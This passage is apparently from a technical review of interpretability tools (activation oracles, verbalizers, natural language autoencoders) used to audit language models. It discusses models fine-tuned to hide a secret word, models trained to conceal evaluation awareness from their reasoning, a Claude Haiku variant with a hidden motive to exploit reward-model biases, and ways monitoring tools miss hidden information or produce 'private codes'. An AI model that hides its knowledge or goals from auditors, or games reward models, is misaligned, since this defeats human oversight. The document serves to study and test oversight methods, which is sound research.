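When an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, they can score each candidate directly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, 2026) tested this method on four oracles that had to find a secret word, and found it more accurate than the four other methods compared. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

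When the candidates appear in the question, their order can affect the scores. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then asked again with the two words swapped. Let $d$ be the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment". In a simple model of the bias,

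$$d_{\text{evaluation first}} = s + w + b, \qquad d_{\text{deployment first}} = s + w - b$$

where $s$ is the signal from the activations, $w$ a general lean toward the word "evaluation", and $b$ the advantage of coming first. The average of the two is $s + w$, so the swap cancels the effect of order but not the lean toward a word. A no-activation run, or activations from neutral prompts, can estimate $w$.

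If $b$ is the same for every item, it also leaves the AUC of a single ordering unchanged, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Swapping is therefore most useful when a researcher reports accuracy or when the effect of order varies between items. In this study, the best result came from the ordering with "deployment" first, not from the average.

To get correct answers to check the oracle against, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final response when it recognized an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The oracle read activations from before the symbol appeared and had to predict whether it would. As a control, they switched off the oracle's adapter, the small set of weights added by its training, and gave the remaining ordinary model the same activations and question. The last column of the table shows the control's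 AUC with its scores reversed, which is 1 minus the original AUC.

| Test prompts | Oracle | Adapter off | Adapter off, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 | 0.638 |

The oracle's AUC was 0.632 and the control's was 0.362. An AUC well below 0.50 means that the scores carry information but point the wrong way. Reversing the control's scores gives an AUC of 0.638, so the control separates the responses as well as the oracle does. The oracle's training made the scores easier to use, because an auditor without labels would not know to reverse them, but it does not seem to have extracted more from the activations. Donnelly and colleagues noticed that the control was too weak, because they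 had chosen the question format that suited the oracle best. When they chose the control's best format from the same 18, its median AUC was 0.580.

Text inversion could also explain the oracle's highest score. BBH prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Linear probes did little better in the same study. The best of ten had a median AUC of 0.661 at the position just before the model's reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 neutral directions, choosing layers by the same procedure, and the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692. The choice of layer could therefore explain the result of an evaluation-awareness probe that scores below 0.692.

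### Training questions and AObench

Bauer and colleagues also tried to build a better oracle. They suspected that the LatentQA questions in the original training set rewarded guessing, because the answers often could not be found in the activations. They replaced these with questions generated by a language model, which splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

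This makes text inversion less useful but does not rule it out. A capable model can often predict from the text alone how an argument will continue. The question may also leak information, because its writer has seen the continuation. For example, "Which other method does the model try?" reveals that the model will try another method. Giving the first part and the question to a text-only model would identify questions that can be answered without the activations.

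Bauer and colleagues built AObench to evaluate the result. It is a set of eleven tests that includes versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks. The original training recipe scored 0.244 after an adjustment for guessing, and the new questions alone raised this to 0.310. With activations from several layers, a stronger injection and training on the target's own reasoning, the score reached 0.435. A measure of how specific the answers were rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

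Some of the benchmark's tests are easier than others to pass by text inversion. In the number-prediction test, the oracle receives activations from an equation and must report numbers in it, which it could do by recovering the text. Jakkli and colleagues had asked for the answer to a calculation, which is harder to get that way.

The new recipe considerably improved the score on the benchmark's same-text test, "Not Just Reading Tokens". But an oracle could pass this test by recovering words from the differing contexts, as it may have done in the edited-reasoning test. The missing-information test is stricter because the researcher knows which answer should change and in which direction.

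Bauer and colleagues then used a control of this kind in training. They used reinforcement learning to reward an oracle partly for changing its answer when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others. An oracle trained this way may learn to vary its answers without making them more accurate, so passing the same control would be weaker evidence after this training than before it.

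## Models trained to hide a secret word

Running two versions of a target model on one complete text is a stricter same-text control than editing the reasoning, because both versions read exactly the same words. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built models that suit this control. Each taboo model is a language model fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from clues during training.

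Later studies use sets of taboo models, each trained from the same base model to hide a different word. A researcher gives every model the same prompt and reads the activations at the same token, so the text, the reader and the reader's prior are identical across models. A reader that works by text inversion will output the same answer for every model, while a reader that decodes the secret will output a different word for each.

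Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 taboo models built on Gemma 2 9B. Using activations from prompts asking for the secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle that always gave the same one of the 20 words would score 5%, so 21% is clearly better than repeating one word. But the overall score doesn't show how often the oracle outputs a particular word, such as "moon", for models that hide a different one.

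### One prompt, three readings

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this on 12 taboo models. They used three copies of each of four base models, with one copy hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They read the models' activations with verbalizers from natural language autoencoders. Each verbalizer had been trained only on the original model, and they applied it to the copies without retraining it.

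At one token of a prompt that asks for the secret word, the three copies of Gemma 3 12B produced three different descriptions. One mentioned moon trivia, another word associations for "ship", and the third vocabulary for snow, ice and weather. The table shows how often this happened across the chat template and the user's message, where the text is the same for all three copies of a base model.

| Base model | Descriptions naming the copy's own word | Descriptions naming either of the other two words |
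|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion and the verbalizer's prior would affect all the copies equally, so neither can explain the gap between the two columns. The copies' replies cannot explain it either, because a model's activation at a prompt token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Qwen has the weakest result of the base models. Its 2.8% covers two wrong words, so the rate for any one wrong word is about 1.4%. Even for Qwen, a description containing "moon" is therefore roughly nine times as likely to come from a copy that hides "moon" as from one that hides another word.

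The thousands of token positions make the evidence look stronger than it is, because positions within one copy are not independent. A fairer test is to shuffle the words among the copies. Three words can be matched to three copies in six ways, so the correct matching would score highest by chance one time in six. It scored highest for all four base models, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,300.

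When Torrielli and colleagues included the copies' replies, the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. But the replies contain hints from which a reader could guess the word, so the shared prompt gives a cleaner result.

### A trace of the training

The comparison shows that information about the secret word reaches the verbalizer through the activations, but not that the copy was using the word when its activations were read. Fine-tuning may instead have left the same trace on many activations, as steering does.

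Some of the results support this. In the Llama copies, the word appeared in descriptions of 21% of positions in the user's message but only 15% of those in the reply, where the model composes its hints and presumably needs the word most. In the Gemma 3 27B copies, the figures were 24% for the user's message and 28% for the reply. In both cases, the word was readable before the model had written anything.

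A lasting trace is useful to an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning has put into a model, but it is a poor proxy for a passing state, such as a suspicion that a particular conversation is a test. Training hasn't added that suspicion to every activation, so its signal may be much weaker, and success on taboo models doesn't show that a reader would detect it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by making ordinary chat 90% of their taboo models' training data, so their 21% may be more realistic, although they also used a different base model and a different kind of reader.

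The secret word may not count as privileged information either, since Cywiński and colleagues also extracted it without using activations. Taboo models are therefore better for checking whether an activation-reading tool works than for showing that an auditor needs one.

### Comparing every model with every word

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the comparison to 20 taboo copies of each of the same four base models. Instead of a copy's activation, they gave the verbalizer the difference

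$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x; \text{copy}) - h_p(x; \text{original})$$

where $h_p(x)$ is the activation at position $p$ of text $x$. Both models process the same text, so the subtraction removes much of what the text contributes and leaves what fine-tuning changed. The 20 prompts were neutral, such as a request for a story about an Icelandic lighthouse, and none of them mentioned a secret.

For most copies, the verbalizer could recover the word. It did best at tokens before the user's message, in the chat template and the system prompt. At those positions the difference vector is identical for all 20 prompts, because the prompts don't differ until later. A 100% hit rate there means repeated success on a single vector, which is much weaker evidence than success on 20 different ones. Within the user's message, hit rates were mostly below 30% but varied less across the copies.

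Two words had suspiciously high hit rates. To find out why, Blasi Núñez and colleagues made a table with a row for each copy and a column for each secret word. Every cell gives the share of that copy's readings that mention that word. The diagonal contains the correct answers, and everything else is a false positive. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

| Copy's secret word | Readings with "book" | Readings with "moon" | Readings with "flag" |
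|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Moon | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| Flag | 41% | 2% | 5% |

A researcher who saw only the diagonal would conclude that the reader detects "book" more than twice as well as "moon". The first column shows that the reader mentions "book" about every copy. Let $m_{ij}$ be the share of readings of copy $i$ that mention word $j$, and $n$ the number of copies. Subtracting the average false-positive rate for each word gives

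$$s_j = m_{jj} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} m_{ij}$$

which is 29.5 points for "book" and 28.5 for "moon". The apparent advantage of "book" has disappeared. The subtraction works like selectivity for probes, except that the false-positive rate comes from other models and not from a second probe.

In the real table for Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings of copies that hid a different word. "Song" was also common, though less so. These verbalizers usually begin by naming a type of document, which may be why such words come up so often. Even if every reading of the copy that hid "book" mentioned the word, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.40, or 2.5. An auditor who knew only that the secret was one of the 20 words would give "book" a 5% chance, and a reading that mentioned "book" would raise that to 12% at most.

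The table can also reveal an error in a single cell. The Gemma 3 12B verbalizer mentioned "blue" in 6.1% of its readings of the "flag" copy, perhaps because flags are associated with colors. This is a different kind of error from the one with "book", and an average over the whole table would hide both.

Training a reader further can change its false positives. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for naming the secret words of six copies, then tested it on seven copies that hid other words. It named the correct word in 35.8% of readings, up from 9.2% before this training, while most wrong words stayed below 2%, so it had learned more than to list nouns. The training removed its tendency to mention "leaf", which had appeared in about 5% of readings of every test copy, but it began to mention "snow", in as many as 12.6% of readings for one copy. An auditor relying on a table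 of false positives made before the training would have been wary of "leaf" instead of "snow".

A table made only of taboo models cannot reveal some false positives. When the researchers halved the reward for the correct word, the verbalizer began to use terms such as "hint" and "secret" at nearly every position, apparently regardless of the vector it received. Every copy in the table has a secret word, so all these readings would count as correct. Detecting the false positives would require copies with similar fine-tuning but no secret word.

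### Oracles that stop reporting a word

A tool can also make the opposite error and miss a word that the model is hiding. An auditor who suspects a model might train an oracle on that model's activations, expecting it to read that model especially well. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that hid "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They trained one oracle on the original model's activations and one on each copy's. All the oracles started from the original model's weights and used the same training questions, so only the source of the activations differed.

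They read each copy's replies under five conditions:

- **Hint:** the user asks for a clue.
- **Direct request:** the user tries to extract the word, for example by posing as an administrator.
- **Silent thought:** the user asks the model to think about the word without revealing it.
- **Fixed text:** the user asks for a hint, but the researchers insert a neutral reply such as "I understand."
- **Off-topic:** the user asks something unrelated, such as the product of 15 and 27.

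The table shows how often each oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. Training on taboo data alone had made these copies cooperative with hints.

| Condition | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on copies hiding other words | Oracle trained on a copy hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Direct request | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Silent thought | 82% | 51% | 18% |
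| Fixed text | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Off-topic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper presents 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over the conditions, but they match the hint condition alone. That condition is also the most open to text inversion, because the replies contain clues. The clues cannot explain the differences between the oracles, though, because all the oracles read the same activations. The matching oracle, trained on a copy with the same secret, did worst in every condition where any oracle succeeded.

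A likely reason is that a trace of the secret word was present throughout the matching oracle's training but never helped it answer a question, so the oracle could learn to ignore the trace without losing accuracy on those questions. The drop from 94% to 71% shows that training on a taboo copy also makes an oracle worse at reading other words, so only part of the loss is specific to the matching word.

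A copy that hid both "leaf" and "moon" isolates that part. When the oracles read its hints, the one trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.069 from the one trained on a "moon" copy. For "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave 0.239 and the "moon" oracle gave 0.143. Both oracles read the same activations, but each gave a lower probability to the word hidden by the copy it was trained on.

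The effect depends on how the copies were trained. When half of their training data was ordinary conversation, the matching oracle named the word in 66% of hint readings, against 73% for the other-word oracles. The gap also nearly vanished for stricter copies that had learned to refuse requests for the secret. Some fine-tuned models may therefore show a smaller loss than the one in the table.

### Fixed text and off-topic questions

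The fixed-text condition is a same-text control. The user's request and the reply are identical for all five copies, so the 68% for the original model's oracle must come from differences in the copies' activations. This is better evidence that the oracle is reading activations than the 94% from hints. For the other oracles, this condition provides little evidence about the specific effect, because a score of 4% leaves almost no room for the matching oracle to do worse.

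Bersia and Gaintseva included the off-topic condition as a negative control. The secret word has no bearing on multiplication, so an oracle that still named it would probably be guessing from a prior. None of the oracles named it, so the original model's oracle is unlikely to have scored well elsewhere by repeating the same word regardless of the input.

But activations may carry a trace of the secret word even when the question is unrelated to it. A probe could use off-topic activations to tell the copies apart with at least 98% accuracy, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words from neutral prompts after subtracting the original model's activations. The 0% could therefore mean either that the word was absent or that the oracles missed it. The condition still works as a check for guessing, but not as a test of whether a model has a secret.

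### Evidence that the word was still there

Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether the failing oracles had lost the word by training linear probes on the oracles' own activations while they answered. With activations from hints, probes near the matching oracles' last layer identified which of the five words the copy was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the original model's oracle and 20% by chance. With fixed text, the probes were right 100% of the time in all the oracles.

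The probes may have recognized the copy instead of the word. Examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting any stable quirk of the "moon" copy. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for their probes on the copies themselves, and it applies equally to the probes inside the oracles. In the off-topic tests, probes inside the fine-tuned oracles still reached 60% to 69% although the oracles never named the word, which adds to the doubt.

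They also partly answered the objection by training probes on some copies and testing them on separately trained copies that hid the same words. The probes transferred well, which a quirk of a single copy would not explain. But this test covered only the copies' activations, not the oracles'.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. The researchers removed the effect of oracle training from six layers at a time and measured the probability that the matching oracle gave to the correct word. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words, by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. For "wave" it rose from 0.13 to about 0.37, still below the 0.64 that the original model's oracle gave. Information that pointed to the word must therefore have reached those layers, although it may have included clues from the hints.

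The failing oracles still answered confidently. When the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy read that copy's hints, it gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The original model's oracle averaged 0.80 and 0.63, so an auditor who relied on confidence would have trusted the worse oracle slightly more.

### When silence is evidence

How much an auditor learns when a reader fails to name a word depends on how often it would have named the word if it were there. Let $s$ be that rate, and $f$ the rate at which the reader names the word when it is absent. The likelihood ratio for silence is

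$$\Lambda_{\text{silence}} = \frac{1 - s}{1 - f}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides "moon", and that $f$ is close to zero. If $s$ is 94%, as in the hint condition, silence lowers that probability to about 6%. If $s$ is 35%, as with the matching oracle, silence lowers it only to 39%. In the off-topic condition, $s$ is zero and silence leaves the probability at 50%. The auditor would see the same output in all three cases and would need a positive control to tell them apart.

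A positive control under easier conditions can give false assurance. The original model's oracle named 94% of the cooperative copies' words from hints. For the strict copies, it named 44% from hints and none from direct requests. The strict copies may have barely represented the word while refusing. If so, the oracle may have read the activations correctly, but an auditor would still be wrong to conclude from its output that the model had no secret.

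Testing the oracle on other secrets is not enough either. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy could still name other words, so it might pass a control that used "moon" and still miss "leaf". An auditor who doesn't know the secret cannot test for it directly, but can use an oracle trained on the original model, if that model is available. If the oracle can only be trained on the suspect model, the auditor could first fine-tune a copy of that model to hide a second, known word, and train the oracle on the copy. If the oracle then failed to report the known word, its failure to report any other secret would be weak evidence that there isn't one.

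## Natural language autoencoders: whether good reconstruction means true explanations

The verbalizers that picked out "moon", "ship" and "snow" came from natural language autoencoders, so these autoencoders' descriptions can carry information that is in a model's activations but not in its text. But one description contains many claims, and an auditor needs to know which of them are true. The method provides only one number for judging them, a measure of how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation.

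### Fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this number as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The score falls below zero if the rebuilt activations are further from the originals than the average is.

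The score depends on which texts go into the average. Suppose 90% of the variance in a large collection lies between topics and 10% within them. A reconstructor that captured 80% of the between-topic variance and none of the within-topic variance would score 0.72, even though its descriptions could not distinguish two texts on the same topic.

### Anthropic's evidence for the method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, using three Claude models. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so recovering the input text from the activations would be enough to pass them.

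The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the target model's behavior would change to match. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it rhymed it with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced every mention of rabbits in the description with mice, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

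This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", a problem that a second experiment avoided. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. However, the behavior was fragile and apparently did not recur on the public version of the model.

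The evidence on evaluation awareness comes closer to a negative control. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Among 50 of the company's own coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer's descriptions may have reflected the topic of the text.

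Ordinary conversations are not a same-text control, because they lack both the contrived wording of a test and the suspicion it might arouse. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried, but it too changes the wording along with any suspicion the wording arouses. Steering is a stricter test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. But the verbalizer may have read the added vector itself, as the activation oracle did with the faint "pirate" vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the rate moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion. They also speculate that a verbalizer, which receives a single activation, has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions than a model with the whole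 transcript.

The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from an invented research paper that the systems scoring its answers had biases, and had learned to exploit them. An AI auditor with an autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

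The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer in this audit started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the invented paper. The crucial phrase could have come from the verbalizer's prior rather than from the activations. Applying the same verbalizer to a version of Haiku without the special training would show how often the verbalizer mentions biased scoring anyway.

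Anthropic also warns that descriptions can be wrong. Another model checked the claims about Opus 4.6's activations against the text and found support for 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims naming a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about finer details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

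The researchers advise auditors to read descriptions for themes, to trust claims more when they recur at neighboring tokens, and to confirm findings with other methods. Checking for recurrence does not catch errors that a verbalizer makes repeatedly, such as the Qwen verbalizer's frequent mentions of "book".

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The training objective has no preference for true descriptions. Let $\pi$ be a rule that replaces each possible description with a different one and never uses the same replacement twice. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, the rebuilt activation is

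$$\mathrm{AR}\left(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\right) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

and the error is exactly what it was before. A pair that wrote "Peru" for every text about Portugal and "Portugal" for every text about Peru would reconstruct activations as well as an accurate pair. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point in general terms. Reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and a false description can be.

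Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that descriptions could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better.

True information can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. In general, for activations of length 1, the lowest achievable error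 is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that could have produced the description. Any detail that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Descriptions still carry specific information in practice. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models and compared each text's description with that of a closely related text, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answered a question like "Who lent the book?" from each description. They measured how many times as likely the correct answer was with the text's own description as with the other text's, a ratio that would be 1 if descriptions conveyed only the topic. The ratio was roughly 2 to 3 at the start of reinforcement learning and rose to between about 3 and 11 within a few hundred updates.

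### A verbalizer that started from false descriptions

Since the training objective allows false descriptions, whether they are true must depend largely on the Claude-written summaries used at the start of training. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of those summaries. In an experiment cited by Lek and colleagues, Zhang and Turner tested how much the summaries matter. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only the instructions given to Claude.

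In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato, and the fine-tuned verbalizer reliably added the sentence. The sentence presumably reflects nothing in Qwen's activations, so it works as a negative control that a sound method should remove. Reinforcement learning ran for 780 iterations and removed the sentence from every description in fewer than 100. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions' metaphors. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200.

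The method passed this control, but the control covers only one kind of error, a sentence that is the same for every activation. Such a sentence cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. The control does not cover false claims that vary with the activation, which can help the reconstructor.

Zhang and Turner therefore also asked Claude for false statements loosely related to the text. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile craft, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A second Claude model later scored how "plausible" the verbalizers' claims were, meaning how true they were of the text.

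| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after fine-tuning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two verbalizers, which scored 0.70 and 0.68, but left a tenfold difference in plausibility. An auditor who had only the reconstruction scores could not have told which verbalizer had started from falsehoods. The normal verbalizer's explanations also became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

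Even in the false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and this one accurate detail may be enough for most of the score. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with those last words, it reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, like the swap of Peru and Portugal.

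The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's documents, but the smaller dataset does not seem to explain the normal verbalizer's low plausibility. Lek and colleagues checked Anthropic's own released autoencoder for the same model and found that the text did not support 92.6% of its claims. For the other three released autoencoders, the unsupported share was between 76% and 83%. These figures include any claim that the text neither states nor implies, so a correct claim about the model's internal state could be counted as unsupported.

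Larger models may do better. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of thematic claims were supported, yet it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's autoencoders. The judges and texts differed, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder that explains more variance.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined which claims the score depends on, using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. The audit measures reconstruction by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average activation, and compares it with a mismatched baseline:

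$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, and the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and activations from other items. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a mismatched one, and 1 means it is perfect.

A language model then changes a single claim $c$ in the description to a false alternative, for example by replacing one king's name with another's. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the score:

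$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with that claim changed. The claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

The descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (interval 1.5% to 2.9%). Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. The verbalizer's reward would usually have been almost the same if it had named the wrong king.

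The audit's positive control weakens this result. When Dingeto tested a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the method were equally sensitive to specific claims, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5% (2.1/0.28). It may be less sensitive to them, since a single name probably affects an activation less than a topic does. If the method detected only one in 20 grounded claims, the true share would be 42%. Dingeto therefore calls the 2% a lower bound.

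Repetition in a description could also hide its grounding, because a description that mentions rabbits five times still indicates a rabbit after one mention changes. This is presumably why Anthropic's researchers edited every mention.

A separate comparison, using linear probes, does not depend on the sensitivity of the flips. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts from the activations about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. Many of the verbalizer's details may therefore not be in the activation, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

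Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out what carries the score.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist. The table shows that meaning matters more than exact wording, but hiding all the content words removes both the gist and the details, so only the flips can separate their effects.

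Two mistakes during the audit show how easily its controls could have gone wrong. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the text around a claim along with the claim itself, and only 68.4% of its edits were valid. These extra changes made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. For the final results, Dingeto used an editor whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. The second mistake was in the mismatched control for the probes, which at first paired each item with the next one in the dataset. Neighboring items often came from the same document and shared its facts, so the control scored above chance. Pairing items half a dataset apart lowered its score to chance.

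### Private codes and a second reconstructor

In the released autoencoder, most details had little detectable effect on the score. Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on invented stories, where the reconstruction depended on false details. Each story has a name, a place and an object before the point where the verbalizer reads the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. The table shows one description, which scored 0.94.

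| Detail | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three false details affect the score, while the one true detail hardly matters. The model has not reached the activity yet, so "paint" cannot be a misreading of it. The verbalizer and the reconstructor have apparently come to use these words as signals for something else, as the imaginary pair used "Peru" for Portugal. Dingeto calls this a private code, and such codes developed in all five runs of the standard training. Across these runs, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

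Dingeto tested whether a code works only between a verbalizer and its own reconstructor by substituting a reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. If only the original reconstructor can decode "mirror", changing the word should no longer affect the reconstruction. For the details that carried codes, the grounded share fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. A third reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same result.

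Anthropic had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French, and found only small losses in reconstruction. Those tests would detect a code that depends on the choice or order of words, but not this kind. The French word for "mirror" has the same meaning, so the original reconstructor could decode it as before.

Nobody has shown that the large released autoencoders contain such codes. The low rate of grounding in the Qwen autoencoder suggests that few single details carry them, but the flips might have missed some. Zhang and Turner's false-start verbalizer is an obvious candidate for the swap. If a normally trained reconstructor could not use its descriptions, the score of 0.68 would depend on a convention between the verbalizer and its own reconstructor.

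### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the Qwen verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, and the independent audit found no more grounding than before. The proposed remedy, RECAP, therefore trains the target model instead. Small linear probes learn alongside it to predict chosen facts from its activations, and their error joins the usual training loss:

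$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probes}}$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the second term. In the invented stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. With Pythia-160M and real text, 44% of the words that a verbalizer reported were correct, up from 6%. A new probe did better than the verbalizer and ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

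The remedy covers only facts that developers choose in advance, but an auditor often doesn't know what a model might be hiding. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the probes. And a probe can detect a fact that may play no part in the model's behavior. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the behavior hardly changed.

### Mathematics without written steps

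Dingeto's audits and the plausibility scores compare descriptions with a text, but auditors also want to know what a model computed from that text. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, used about 900 competition problems for school students and told each target model to answer immediately, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. To help the model, they put ten solved examples in the prompt and stated each problem five times.

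They applied the released verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to the last activation before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed the model's answer, method, intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning, and any mistake that led to a wrong answer.

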